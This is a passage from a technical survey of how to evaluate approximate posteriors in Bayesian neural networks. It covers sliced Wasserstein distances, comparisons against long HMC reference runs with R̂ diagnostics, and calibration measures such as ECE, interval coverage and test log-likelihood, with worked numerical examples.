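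In the previous section's example with 1,000 independent standard normal weights, the full W₂ between two sets of 1,000 draws from the same distribution was above 40, which hid an error of 0.1 in every mean. The sliced W₂ between the same two sets is only about 0.08. With the error in the means, it rises to about 0.13, so the error is easy to detect.

Using only L random directions adds an error to the sliced distance that shrinks like 1/√L. In high dimensions, if the approximation is wrong only in its means, 128 directions give the distance to within about 6%, and 1,000 give it to within about 2%. More directions are needed when the distance varies more from one direction to another. For 64 × 64 colour images, which have 12,288 dimensions, Nadjahi and colleagues (2021) say that even 10,000 random directions are too few to capture the relevant information.

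### How it relates to the full distance

The sliced distance is at most W₂/√d. To see why, take the optimal transport plan for W₂ and project each matched pair of points onto a random direction. The projected pairs form a valid plan in one dimension. Projection keeps on average 1/d of any squared displacement, so the mean squared distance between projected pairs, averaged over directions, is W₂²/d. In each direction, the optimal one-dimensional plan has a mean squared distance no larger than that of the projected plan.

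This bound is exact when the two distributions differ only by a shift. Otherwise, the sliced distance can be much smaller, so multiplying it by √d to put it back on the scale of W₂ gives only a lower bound on W₂.

The sliced distance gives an upper bound on the full distance, but the bound is nearly useless for networks. For a family of related distances, on distributions confined to a ball, Nadjahi and colleagues (2020) prove that the full distance is at most a constant times the sliced distance raised to the power 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. They describe this exponent as intrinsic to slicing. With 100 weights, the sliced distance must shrink by a factor of about 10^30 to halve the bound.

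The sliced Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero only if they are equal. If the sliced distance between a sequence of approximations and the target tends to zero, the approximations converge to the target. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) credits this result to Nicolas Bonnotte's 2013 work. These results cover only distances that equal or approach zero, so they do not show how good an approximation with a sliced distance of 0.1 is.

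### An error that nearly disappears

W₂ and sliced W₂ can differ widely, as they do in the linear model whose output f is the average of K weights. At K = 100, the best mean-field q has a W₂ of 8.0 from the posterior, but a sliced W₂ of 0.42, or 4.2 after multiplying by √100. The direction in which all the weights move together, which determines f, contributes 42.5 of the squared W₂ of 64.

In 100 dimensions, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, with a component of about 0.1 along it. Along a typical random direction, the posterior has a standard deviation of 9.95 and q has 9.53, so q looks 4% too narrow. Along the direction that determines f, the standard deviations are 3.0 and 9.5, so q is about three times as wide as the posterior. Only about one random direction in 800 is close enough to the one that determines f for q to look too wide. Using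 more random directions would not reveal this, because the sliced Wasserstein distance of 0.42 is already the exact average over all directions.

There is a more general reason. Projections add up many weights, and sums of many weakly dependent variables are close to Gaussian. Nadjahi and colleagues (2021) use this to approximate the sliced distance without any random directions:

SW₂² ≈ [(√V − √V′)² + ‖m − m′‖²] / d

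Here m and m′ are the means of the two distributions, and V and V′ are their variances summed over all the weights. The approximation error provably vanishes as d grows if the weights depend only weakly on one another. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 draws, the formula took 0.02 seconds, while 5,000 random directions took more than 8 seconds and were less accurate.

For the linear model, the formula gives 0.420 and the exact value is 0.424. This accuracy makes the formula useful as a fast approximation, but it also exposes a weakness of the sliced distance as a test of quality. When the formula is accurate, the distance depends almost entirely on the means and one number for the overall spread, so it is close to zero for any two distributions that agree on these, even if their correlations differ.

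The next table compares three approximations for K = 100. The first is the mean-field q with the highest ELBO. The second is also mean-field but gives each weight its true posterior variance. The third takes the first q and corrects its variance only along the direction that determines f.

| approximation | W₂ | sliced W₂ | W₂ between the distributions of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest ELBO | 8.00 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
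| true variance for each weight | 6.95 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| highest ELBO, corrected along f | 4.63 | 0.46 | 0 |

The sliced distance ranks the three approximations in the opposite order from their errors in f. The second looks almost perfect by this measure because it matches the posterior's total variance, although it has the least accurate distribution of f. Correcting the first makes f exact but raises the sliced distance, because the excess variance along f had partly made up for the variance missing in all other directions.

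The sliced distance can just as easily miss an error in a single important weight. For example, the bias added to a network's output shifts every prediction. Consider a network with 1,000 weights, each with a posterior standard deviation of 1. If q places the output bias one standard deviation too high and gets everything else right, the sliced distance is 0.03, which is less than the 0.08 between two sets of 1,000 draws from the same distribution.

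### Measuring the noise floor

A sliced distance therefore needs a baseline. Spence, Liaudat and colleagues (2026) measured one in *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels* before interpreting their scores. They trained networks to sample from the posterior over a sharp image given a blurred one, and tested them on handwritten digits. Because each observation comes with only one true image, they compared pairs of true images and observations with pairs of generated images and observations. They used 1,000 directions and two separate sets of 5,000 test images.

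The baseline is the distance between two sets of 5,000 genuine pairs, computed ten times. It was 5.57 × 10^(−5), with a spread of 0.51 × 10^(−5). The tested methods scored between 6.72 and 11.66 on the same scale. The paper's sampler scored 6.72 with 32 steps and 6.95 with 64 steps, a difference smaller than the baseline's spread. So the sliced distance does not show which is better, although the 64-step version did better on nearly every other measure.

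One of those measures was a Wasserstein distance between 12-number summaries of the images, computed by a separate network. This distance fell from 0.54 to 0.35 between 32 and 64 steps. The two distances also gave different rankings for a conventional Markov chain sampler, which came last of seven on the sliced distance but third on the summary distance. Spence and colleagues warn that the summaries may slightly favour that sampler, because its prior and the summarising network came from the same training run.

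Other choices vary widely between papers. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) uses 128 directions and 262,144 reference draws, balanced across several chains. All the methods share the same directions, so none can score better just by drawing luckier ones. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026) uses 200 directions but only 1,000 draws from each distribution. Spence and colleagues average the one-dimensional distances, while the standard definition takes the root of their mean square, which is never smaller. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same posterior.

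### Heavy tails and biased references

A few extreme draws can dominate an average of squared differences. Wang and colleagues faced this problem with a two-dimensional Student t target with 2 degrees of freedom. The target's variance is infinite, so its W₂ distance from any approximation with finite variance is also infinite. They discarded every draw from q or the reference with a coordinate beyond ±8, then computed the sliced distance on the rest using 5,000 directions.

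The result is stable, but it describes only the middle of the distribution. A single Student t variable with 2 degrees of freedom has about 1.5% of its mass beyond ±8, and an approximation with no mass there can get a perfect score. Truncation removes the error that made the variance arbitrarily wrong in the earlier Student t example. It also hides how many draws each side lost, unless that number is reported separately.

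The reference is the other weak point, because a distance to reference draws is a distance to whatever distribution produced them. The sliced distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

|SW₂(q, reference) − SW₂(q, posterior)| ≤ SW₂(reference, posterior)

Error in the reference draws can make the score too high or too low, by as much as the error itself. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a common source of reference draws, moves the weights a small step uphill on the log posterior, often with a minibatch gradient, then adds random noise and repeats. Unlike HMC, it normally has no accept-or-reject step to correct the error that comes from a finite step size. For a standard normal target and a step size of 0.2, the update is w ← 0.8w + √0.4 ε, which settles at a standard deviation of 1.054 instead of 1. Noise in the gradient increases the standard deviation further.

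Suppose the posterior consists of independent standard normal weights, and three approximations differ only in their standard deviation:

| standard deviation of q | sliced W₂ to the exact posterior | sliced W₂ to the Langevin reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.154 |

The sliced Wasserstein distance ranks the exact posterior second, behind an approximation that shares the reference's error. Collecting more reference draws makes this ranking more certain without correcting it.

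Wang and colleagues do use Langevin draws as a reference, though for a different score and with much smaller steps. Their problem is a random path with 100 unknown points. For each method, they fit a smooth density to the draws of each point separately, then add up the log densities at 1,000 reference draws. This score compares one coordinate at a time, which amounts to using only the directions along the axes, as in the first row of the two-draw example. They acknowledge that it does not capture the joint distribution. The reference scores 75.3 and their method scores 75.2.

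In their experiments on BNNs with 301 to 751 weights, they report prediction error and test likelihood but neither score. *Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (2026) makes the same choice, reporting W₂ for its other targets but omitting it for BNNs, and explains that no exact posterior draws exist for them. It instead uses the negative log-likelihood of held-out data, computed for each weight setting and then averaged. That average does not reward a correct spread, since a q that puts all its mass on the single best setting would score better than the exact posterior.

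When exact draws from the target are available, the same comparison can test the sampler. *Repulsive Monte Carlo on the sphere for the sliced Wasserstein distance* (2025) measures the sliced W₁ between the output of several HMC variants and 10,000 independent draws from a known target. One variant has part of its automatic tuning switched off on purpose.

### Choosing the directions

Several variants of the distance choose directions differently, some only to reduce the error from using finitely many. Using orthogonal directions avoids redundancy, and repulsive methods spread directions over the sphere more evenly than independent draws would. Both still estimate the same average, so in the linear model they would converge to 0.42.

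The max-sliced distance replaces the average with the largest one-dimensional distance over all directions. In the linear model, the best direction is the one that determines f, and the max-sliced W₂ is 6.5, close to the full value of 8.0. Finding that direction requires an optimisation, which can stop at a poor local maximum. The optimisation also fits sampling noise, because two independent sets of n draws have slightly different means, and projecting onto the direction that joins those means preserves the whole difference. With 100 weights and 1,000 draws from the linear model's posterior on each side, this difference alone makes the max-sliced distance between two sets from the same distribution at least about 4.5. For a network with as many weights as draws, each weight with a standard deviation of 1, the same lower bound is about 1.4, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary sliced distance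 at n = 1,000. One remedy is to choose the direction with half the draws and compute the distance with the other half.

Distributional slicing is a compromise that learns a distribution over directions, concentrated on the informative ones. Nadjahi and colleagues (2021) point out that such variants require an optimisation that can be solved only approximately, which adds computation and error.

Generalised slicing replaces the linear projection with a nonlinear function of the weights, and *Fast Approximation of the Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Distance* (2022) extends the Gaussian shortcut to this case. For a BNN, the most useful nonlinear function is the network's output at a chosen input, which is already available.

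### Slicing predictions

To compare predictions, we run the network on M test inputs with each draw of the weights, so each draw gives a list of M outputs. The same four steps then give the sliced distance between the two sets of lists. Reordering the hidden units does not change the outputs, so a sampling run that visits only one copy of a peak is as good a reference for this comparison as one that visits every copy. In the linear model, the distance is 0.65 (last column of the earlier table), for an output whose posterior standard deviation is 0.30.

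Slicing is also less wasteful here, because the outputs at different inputs tend to be strongly correlated, so the Gaussian shortcut, which needs weak dependence, no longer applies. Suppose the outputs at 100 inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5 under the posterior, while q makes them independent. Comparing the two distributions at any single input gives a distance of zero, but the sliced distance is 0.29, well above the noise floor of 0.08 for 1,000 draws.

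Averaging can still dilute a local error. If q is exact at 99 inputs and its mean is off by 1 at the hundredth, the sliced distance is only 0.1. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, mean-field networks were inaccurate mainly between clusters of training data, so a test set drawn from the clusters would contain few or no inputs from these gaps. Reporting the one-dimensional distance at each input, including some placed in the gaps, shows where the error is.

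## What do comparisons with long sampling runs show?

The Wasserstein and sliced Wasserstein distances need draws from the exact posterior. For a real network, the closest substitute is draws from a very long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Researchers treat these draws as a reference posterior and measure how far from it the approximations are that come from methods that need less computation. Accuracy on held-out data cannot replace this comparison, because a method can predict well without approximating the posterior well.

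A reference run has to target the same posterior as the methods under test, with the same architecture, prior, likelihood and training data. Its sampler has to leave that posterior unchanged, which rules out Langevin sampling with minibatches. The run also has to be long enough for independent chains to give the same answer.

### HMC on 512 processors

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried to meet these conditions. They sampled the posterior of ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They also sampled the posterior of a CNN-LSTM, a text network that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

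Because every step of HMC uses the whole training set, the researchers split the data across 512 TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, and used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images so that the data divided evenly. They replaced batch normalisation with a layer that normalises each image separately, because batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch, and the likelihood then no longer has one factor per image. They also replaced ReLU units with a smooth alternative, which raised HMC's acceptance rate, and used no data augmentation.

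The length of each HMC trajectory also affects how independent successive draws are. On a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation α in every direction, the sampler's position oscillates like a weight on a spring. After a quarter of an oscillation, which takes a trajectory of length πα/2, the position depends only on the random starting momentum, so the new draw is independent of the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used the prior's standard deviation for α, and later found that most weights do have about that spread under HMC.

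For ResNet-20, the rule gives a trajectory length of 0.70. With a step size of 0.00001, one draw takes 70,248 steps and about an hour of computing. Each step is a full pass through the data. The experiment used three chains of 290 draws and discarded the first 50 of each, which left 720. Including the discarded draws, sampling took over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for ordinary training.

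### Checking convergence with R̂

R̂ (pronounced "R-hat") compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each chain. Pick a single number that every draw determines, such as one weight or the predicted probability of one class. Let W be its average variance within a chain, and V the variance of the averages of the M chains. For long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues use comes to

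R̂ ≈ 1 + (1 + 1/M) V/W

If all the chains sample the same distribution, V is close to zero and R̂ is close to 1. If they sample different regions, R̂ is larger.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₁ tanh(w₂x) shows why it matters which quantity R̂ is computed for. Suppose one chain stays near (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), and w₁ has a variance of 0.25 within each. The chain averages of w₁ are 1 and −1, so V is 2 and R̂ for w₁ is 13. But the two peaks describe the same functions, so R̂ for the output at any input is about 1, and either chain gives the right predictions even though the chains have not mixed over the weights.

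Izmailov and colleagues found a similar pattern. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most weights also had a low R̂, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. A single chain produced varied predictions, and splitting the same computation between two or three chains helped only slightly.

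A value of 1.1 is a fairly loose standard, because with three chains it allows the chain averages to scatter by about a quarter of the standard deviation within a chain.

Given these results, the HMC runs are a more reliable reference for predictions than for weights. A Wasserstein distance from q to the sampled weights would depend partly on which copies of a peak the three chains happened to reach.

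### Agreement and total variation

Izmailov and colleagues use two scores to compare a method's predictions with those of HMC. Agreement is the fraction of test inputs for which both give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that do not overlap.

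A method can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and another method gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, they agree on the top class, but the total variation between them is 0.3. If HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the other method gives 0.49 and 0.51, they disagree on the top class, but the total variation is only 0.02.

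The table gives the results for ResNet-20. The last two columns use CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at several intensities. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of ordinary networks, here 50, trained from different random starting points. SGLD is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, and SGHMC adds momentum to it. The cyclical variant repeatedly raises and lowers the step size to help the chain reach new regions.

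| method | accuracy | agreement with HMC | total variation from HMC | accuracy, corrupted images | total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 | 78.2% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% | 0.214 |
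| deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% | 0.245 |
| one ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% | 0.334 |

Deep ensembles matched HMC's predictions more closely than mean-field variational inference did, although they are not trained to approximate a posterior. An ensemble covers many peaks of the posterior but ignores the spread around each one, whereas a mean-field Gaussian covers some of the spread around a single peak. Covering many peaks apparently mattered more for these predictions. The study's text reports that ensembles were closer to HMC than SGLD in total variation, but its table shows SGLD slightly closer.

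Izmailov and colleagues obtained the variational result with one fitting procedure, which started the means of q at the weights of a trained network and ran the Adam optimiser for 300 passes through the data. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the error comes from the mean-field family and how much from the optimiser.

We can also infer little about the ELBO gap from the scores. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(gap/2), so even if the HMC draws were exact, a total variation of 0.136 would imply only that the gap is at least 0.04 nats. Both scores are computed one test input at a time, so they don't capture errors in how predictions at different inputs vary together.

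The HMC row gives a noise floor by comparing one chain with the other two. They disagree about the top class on 6% of test images, and the total variation between their predictions is 0.074. Sampling noise alone would probably give a smaller total variation, since this many independent draws would give about 0.03 even on an image where half the draws are certain of one class and half of another. The rest probably comes from correlated draws or from chains that cover different regions.

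This floor is larger than the 0.021 difference between deep ensembles and mean-field inference, so an error in the reference could reverse their order, as it did with the biased Langevin reference in the previous section. The HMC error would have to favour the ensemble specifically, which seems unlikely, but R̂ cannot rule it out.

### Corrupted images

HMC had the best accuracy on the ordinary test images, level with cyclical SGHMC, and the worst on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy fell by 19 points, while SGLD's fell by 11. When the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network did better than HMC. Among the SGHMC variants, the one that came closer to HMC was also less robust.

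A plausible explanation is that the data leave some directions in weight space unconstrained. For example, in a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ where x₂ is zero in every training example, the exact posterior for w₂ is the prior, with a standard deviation of 1, whereas ordinary training with weight decay sets w₂ to zero. If corruption changes x₂ to 1, every posterior draw adds a random error to its output, while the ordinarily trained model's output does not change. Lowering the temperature narrows the posterior over such weights, and Izmailov and colleagues found that it made HMC more robust to noise.

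HMC was better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. When both were trained on CIFAR-10, HMC was more confident about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random photograph of a house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the ensemble. A method that moves closer to HMC can therefore improve on one task and get worse on another.

### Does a chain have to mix over the weights?

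Lucius Bushnaq argues in a forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that the HMC runs did not cover the posterior properly. He says the chains have to mix over weights, not just over functions, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. He suspects that the chains jumped between regions and spent too much time in small ones, which would explain why their predictions generalised worse than those of ordinary training.

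The last part of the argument is weak. HMC was six points more accurate than a single ordinary network on the standard test set and was less accurate only on corrupted images. Bayes' rule does not guarantee good predictions on those images because they do not come from the distribution the model assumes.

The mechanism he proposes is also doubtful. HMC's accept-or-reject step leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved freely between regions would spend time in each in proportion to its posterior probability over a long run.

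However, his objection to R̂ is sound. Suppose 99% of the posterior probability lies in a region that no chain has found. All the chains then sample the same remaining 1%, R̂ is close to 1 for every prediction, and the reference is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that no test can exclude this.

In the same paper, they explain that they care mostly about mixing over functions, because the functions make the predictions. That priority is right for the copies of a peak created by reordering hidden units, since no realistic run could visit them all. But a large R̂ for a weight does not show whether the chains are stuck at different copies or at different functions, and a small R̂ for the predictions covers only the inputs tested. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, reject both checks, calling weight diagnostics uninformative for networks and warning that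 function diagnostics can make chains look misleadingly alike.

The HMC runs are therefore best treated as a strong approximation with an error of at least several hundredths in total variation. Comparing a method with them can show that its predictions are far from the posterior's, but can't confirm that they are close.

### The 2021 competition

A competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 used HMC runs of this kind as the target. The organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), lists a light track with only CIFAR-10 and an extended track that added photographs of the retina, other small medical images and regression problems. Teams had to use the same network as the HMC run, but they could use data augmentation, which the HMC runs did not.

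According to the entry guide, *Getting Started*, teams first developed their methods against published HMC predictions and then applied them to new models and data sets. For classification, they submitted class probabilities, which are needed to compute agreement and total variation. For regression, they submitted 1,000 draws from the predictive distribution at each test input, enough to compute a one-dimensional Wasserstein distance.

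*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the competition's winning entries all used approximations with several peaks. This fits the ResNet-20 results, where deep ensembles beat a single mean-field Gaussian.

A team led by Thomas Möllenhoff of the Japanese research institute RIKEN won first place. Their method comes from two papers on the Bayesian learning rule, which derives training algorithms from variational inference with natural gradients (RIKEN-AIP, 2021). One of the papers addresses how to keep variances positive during updates, as does IVON's correction. So the weakness of mean-field inference in the 2021 study does not extend to variational methods in general.

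### How large a network can samplers reach now?

Samplers have now been run on networks hundreds of times larger than ResNet-20, but they do this by giving up some of the properties that made HMC a reference. The table lists recent examples, with the sizes of the three largest taken from Sommer and Rügamer.

| sampler | network | weights sampled | gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, 2021 | ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | full data |
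| pSMILE | ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | minibatch |
| pSMILE | vision transformer | 22 million | minibatch |
| SMS-UBU | wide convolutional network | 73 million | minibatch |
| SGHMC | part of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 218 million | minibatch |

pSMILE comes from Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* It builds on a sampler that moves through weight space at constant speed and changes only its direction. With full-data gradients, *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) applied that sampler to small networks, such as three hidden layers of 16 units.

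Sommer and colleagues prove that a sampler using minibatches settles on the wrong distribution if the gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They reduce the error by rescaling each weight according to its noise. On one ten-dimensional test target with correlated noise, this lowered their measure of squared bias from 0.502 to 0.055, compared with 0.0001 for full-data gradients.

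*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) introduces SMS-UBU, a sampling method that goes through the minibatches in a random order and then in reverse. This cancels much of the error from using one minibatch at a time. The paper proves that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size, assuming the posterior has a single peak. For neural networks, Paulin and colleagues use the method to explore the regions around individual peaks.

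Full-data HMC can also handle larger networks if it samples only some of the weights. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) first fit a variational posterior and identify the weights that most affect the predictions. They then run HMC on those weights and fix the others at their variational means. This method works on networks with up to hundreds of thousands of weights, but it samples the posterior conditional on the fixed weights, so it leaves out any uncertainty that comes from them.

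Thiagarajan and colleagues also report that variational inference tends to overstate the uncertainty of predictions compared with HMC. Mean-field inference likewise overstated the output variance in the linear model with K weights. But on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that mean-field predictions were more confident than HMC's. The direction of the error depends on the problem, so a single reference run cannot establish a general rule.

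Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training and often predicts better than variational inference or deep ensembles. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, and that sampling in practice remains an approximation. The large runs start from trained networks and tend to stay near them. They are therefore an alternative to variational inference, but a poor way to check a q centred on the same trained network.

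In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the full-data HMC runs of 2021 as the gold standard. The largest GPT-2 model that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON has nearly 3,000 times as many weights as the ResNet-20 in those runs.

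## Does good calibration mean a good posterior?

Few researchers have the compute for HMC runs like those on ResNet-20, so most judge a variational posterior by its predictions on held-out data. They report the test log-likelihood or the calibration error, which is the mismatch between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Both scores need only labelled examples, but they measure how well the network's predictions match the data, whereas the ELBO gap measures how far q is from the exact posterior. A good score can come from an accurate posterior under a good model, or from a poor posterior whose errors happen to offset the model's.

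### Expected calibration error

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. The classifier is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.9 are right. To measure this, one sorts the N test predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch over the bins. With n_b predictions in bin b, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

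Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 400 with confidence 0.6, of which 65% are right. It is overconfident by 0.10 in the first group and underconfident by 0.05 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The ECE depends on the number of bins, which the analyst has to set by hand, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* notes. Wide bins can hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. If all 1,000 predictions in the example shared one bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.74 and the ECE 0.04. If the less confident group had also been right 75% of the time, the two groups' errors would have cancelled completely and the one-bin ECE would be zero.

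Narrow bins can produce a large ECE even when the true calibration error is zero. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,000 test predictions with confidences close to 0.8. In a bin of 100 predictions, the accuracy differs from the confidence by about 0.03 by chance, so ten such bins give an ECE of about 0.03. The ECE rises to about 0.10 with 100 bins of ten predictions, and to 0.32 with 1,000 bins of one.

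Some newer estimators correct for this bias. *V-ECE* (2026) tests several on tasks built from real classifiers so that the true calibration error is known. Its own estimator fits a function that corrects the classifier's probabilities, and applies it only to test examples not used in the fit. This estimator and a debiased version of the ECE can both be negative, in which case the paper reports zero.

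### Coverage of prediction intervals

For regression, the usual check is the coverage of 95% prediction intervals, which is the fraction of test observations that fall inside them. Coverage far below 0.95 means the intervals are too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Very wide intervals cover everything, so researchers also report the average width.

In the linear model whose output f is the average of K weights, coverage can reveal little about the quality of the approximate posterior. The table gives the forecast for one new observation, with coverage averaged over many data sets simulated from the model.

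| forecast from | variance | width of 95% interval | coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact posterior | 1.09 | 4.09 | 0.950 |
| best mean-field q, K = 10 | 1.50 | 4.80 | 0.978 |
| best mean-field q, K = 100 | 1.91 | 5.42 | 0.990 |
| prior | 2.00 | 5.54 | 0.950 |

At K = 10, the observation noise hides most of q's error in f, and the coverage is off by less than 0.03. The prior does not use the data, but it has perfect coverage because the simulated observations come from it. By coverage alone, it ranks above both mean-field posteriors, even though they have the correct mean for f. Only the width shows that the prior's forecast is the least informative of the four.

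Calibration has the same limitation in classification. A classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it has a confidence of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.1 and an ECE of zero. A q that has collapsed to the prior gives the same forecast if the prior is symmetric across the classes.

Calibration also doesn't require a posterior. Temperature scaling can make an ordinary trained network, with one setting of its weights, well calibrated. It divides the network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, using the constant that works best on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the improvement holds only for data like the training data.

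### How well calibrated are variational networks?

On one classification task, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* measured an ECE of 0.0082 for a network trained with Bayes by Backprop, at an accuracy of 98.15%. A variant that multiplies an ordinary weight matrix by random rank-one factors was slightly more accurate, at 98.21%, but had an ECE of 0.0187. The ranking was the same under four ways of binning, so the choice of bins does not explain the difference. However, the network with the best ECE did not have the best log loss. The Bayes by Backprop network had a log loss of 0.080, while a low-rank variant with an ECE of 0.0117 had a log loss of 0.061.

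*VIKING* (2025), which proposes a method with a richer variational family, reports particularly good calibration on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Its comparison on a one-dimensional regression problem is more informative about the posterior. IVON fitted the data well, but its weight samples gave no useful information about uncertainty. The new method's predictions spread out near the edge of the data and beyond it.

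Gillis and Trappenberg compare published benchmarks and rate methods as low, medium or high. They rate deep ensembles high for calibration and variational networks medium. Markov chain Monte Carlo also gets a medium, although it is the family of methods that comes closest to the exact posterior. The ratings are rough because they draw on studies with different networks and data, but they don't suggest that a more faithful posterior brings better calibration.

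Calibration may depend as much on how a network was tuned as on how it was fitted. Heek (2018), in *Well-Calibrated Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that variational and sampling methods were well calibrated only when he tuned their settings for calibration instead of accuracy. He compared each network's actual error rate with the rate implied by its probabilities. On images of clothing, a carefully initialised Bayes by Backprop network had an implied error rate of 9.2% and an actual rate of 9.1%. For a version of dropout with Gaussian noise, the implied rate was 5.1% and the actual rate was 8.8%.

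That Bayes by Backprop network had not reached the maximum of its ELBO, because Heek started the variances small and stopped training while they were still growing. When he let them grow faster on MNIST, the ELBO became much higher, which made the gap smaller, but the network fitted the data very poorly and made worse predictions.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) traces the calibration errors of BNNs to wrong models and approximate inference, and adds a calibration penalty to the variational objective to correct for both. Within a given variational family, the resulting q can't have a smaller ELBO gap than the q that maximises the ordinary ELBO, so any gain in calibration over that q comes with an equal or larger gap.

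*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that variational networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and attributes this to an approximation that makes the posterior too narrow. It also takes the benefit of cold posteriors as evidence that the ELBO alone does not produce calibrated forecasts. That inference is doubtful because Wenzel and colleagues found the same benefit with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which does not use the ELBO.

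### When the exact posterior is miscalibrated

Bayes' rule guarantees calibrated forecasts only on average over data sets that the model itself generates. Heek presents a theorem that every probabilistic model is calibrated in expectation under its own distribution. He stresses that this guarantee is weak, because it holds even for a model that makes every prediction with certainty.

If the model is wrong, even the exact posterior can be poorly calibrated. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, simulate 100 observations of y = x plus noise, where the noise variance grows with x. They fit a straight line assuming the noise variance is always 1. The real variance is 1.69 at x = 0 and 3.13 at x = 2, so the exact posterior's 95% intervals cover only about 87% of new observations at x = 0 and 73% at x = 2. Because these intervals already come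 from the exact posterior, better inference cannot improve their coverage, but a less accurate approximation can.

They show this with the test log-likelihood, the average log of the probability density that a forecast gives to held-out observations. Unlike the ECE, it penalises a forecast that ignores its input. Apart from a constant, it estimates

−KL(true distribution of the data||forecast)

The exact posterior does not appear in this expression, so the score measures how close a forecast is to the data. It would measure closeness to the exact posterior's forecast only if that forecast matched the data.

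Deshpande and colleagues first approximated the posterior with a Gaussian that has the same variance for slope and intercept. Its Wasserstein distance W₂ from the exact posterior was about 0.0001. They then widened this Gaussian in steps and scored each version on 10,000 new observations. The score improved with each step. The 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07] under the exact posterior and [−0.29, 1.99] under the best-scoring approximation. The second interval includes zero, so a researcher who chose the approximation by its score could no longer say that y depends on x.

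The extra width helps because it compensates for the missing noise. At x = 2, the data have a variance of 3.13, while the predictive variance is 1.06 under the exact posterior and 2.69 under the widest approximation. At x = −2, where the data have a variance of only 1.13, the widest approximation is much too uncertain, but it loses less there than it gains on the noisy side.

Nobody would widen a posterior on purpose, so they also tried SWAG, a standard method that runs an optimiser around a good solution and fits a Gaussian to the parameter settings it visits. The optimiser's step size controls the width of that Gaussian. When they fitted a straight line to 500 observations of a curve, the step size with the highest test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation of those tried. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], while the exact interval was [−1.96, −1.79].

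In another example, only ten observations are used, and they do come from a straight line with the noise level the model assumes. Moderately widened approximations still scored higher than the exact posterior, by more than the sampling error, but the score fell again when they became very wide.

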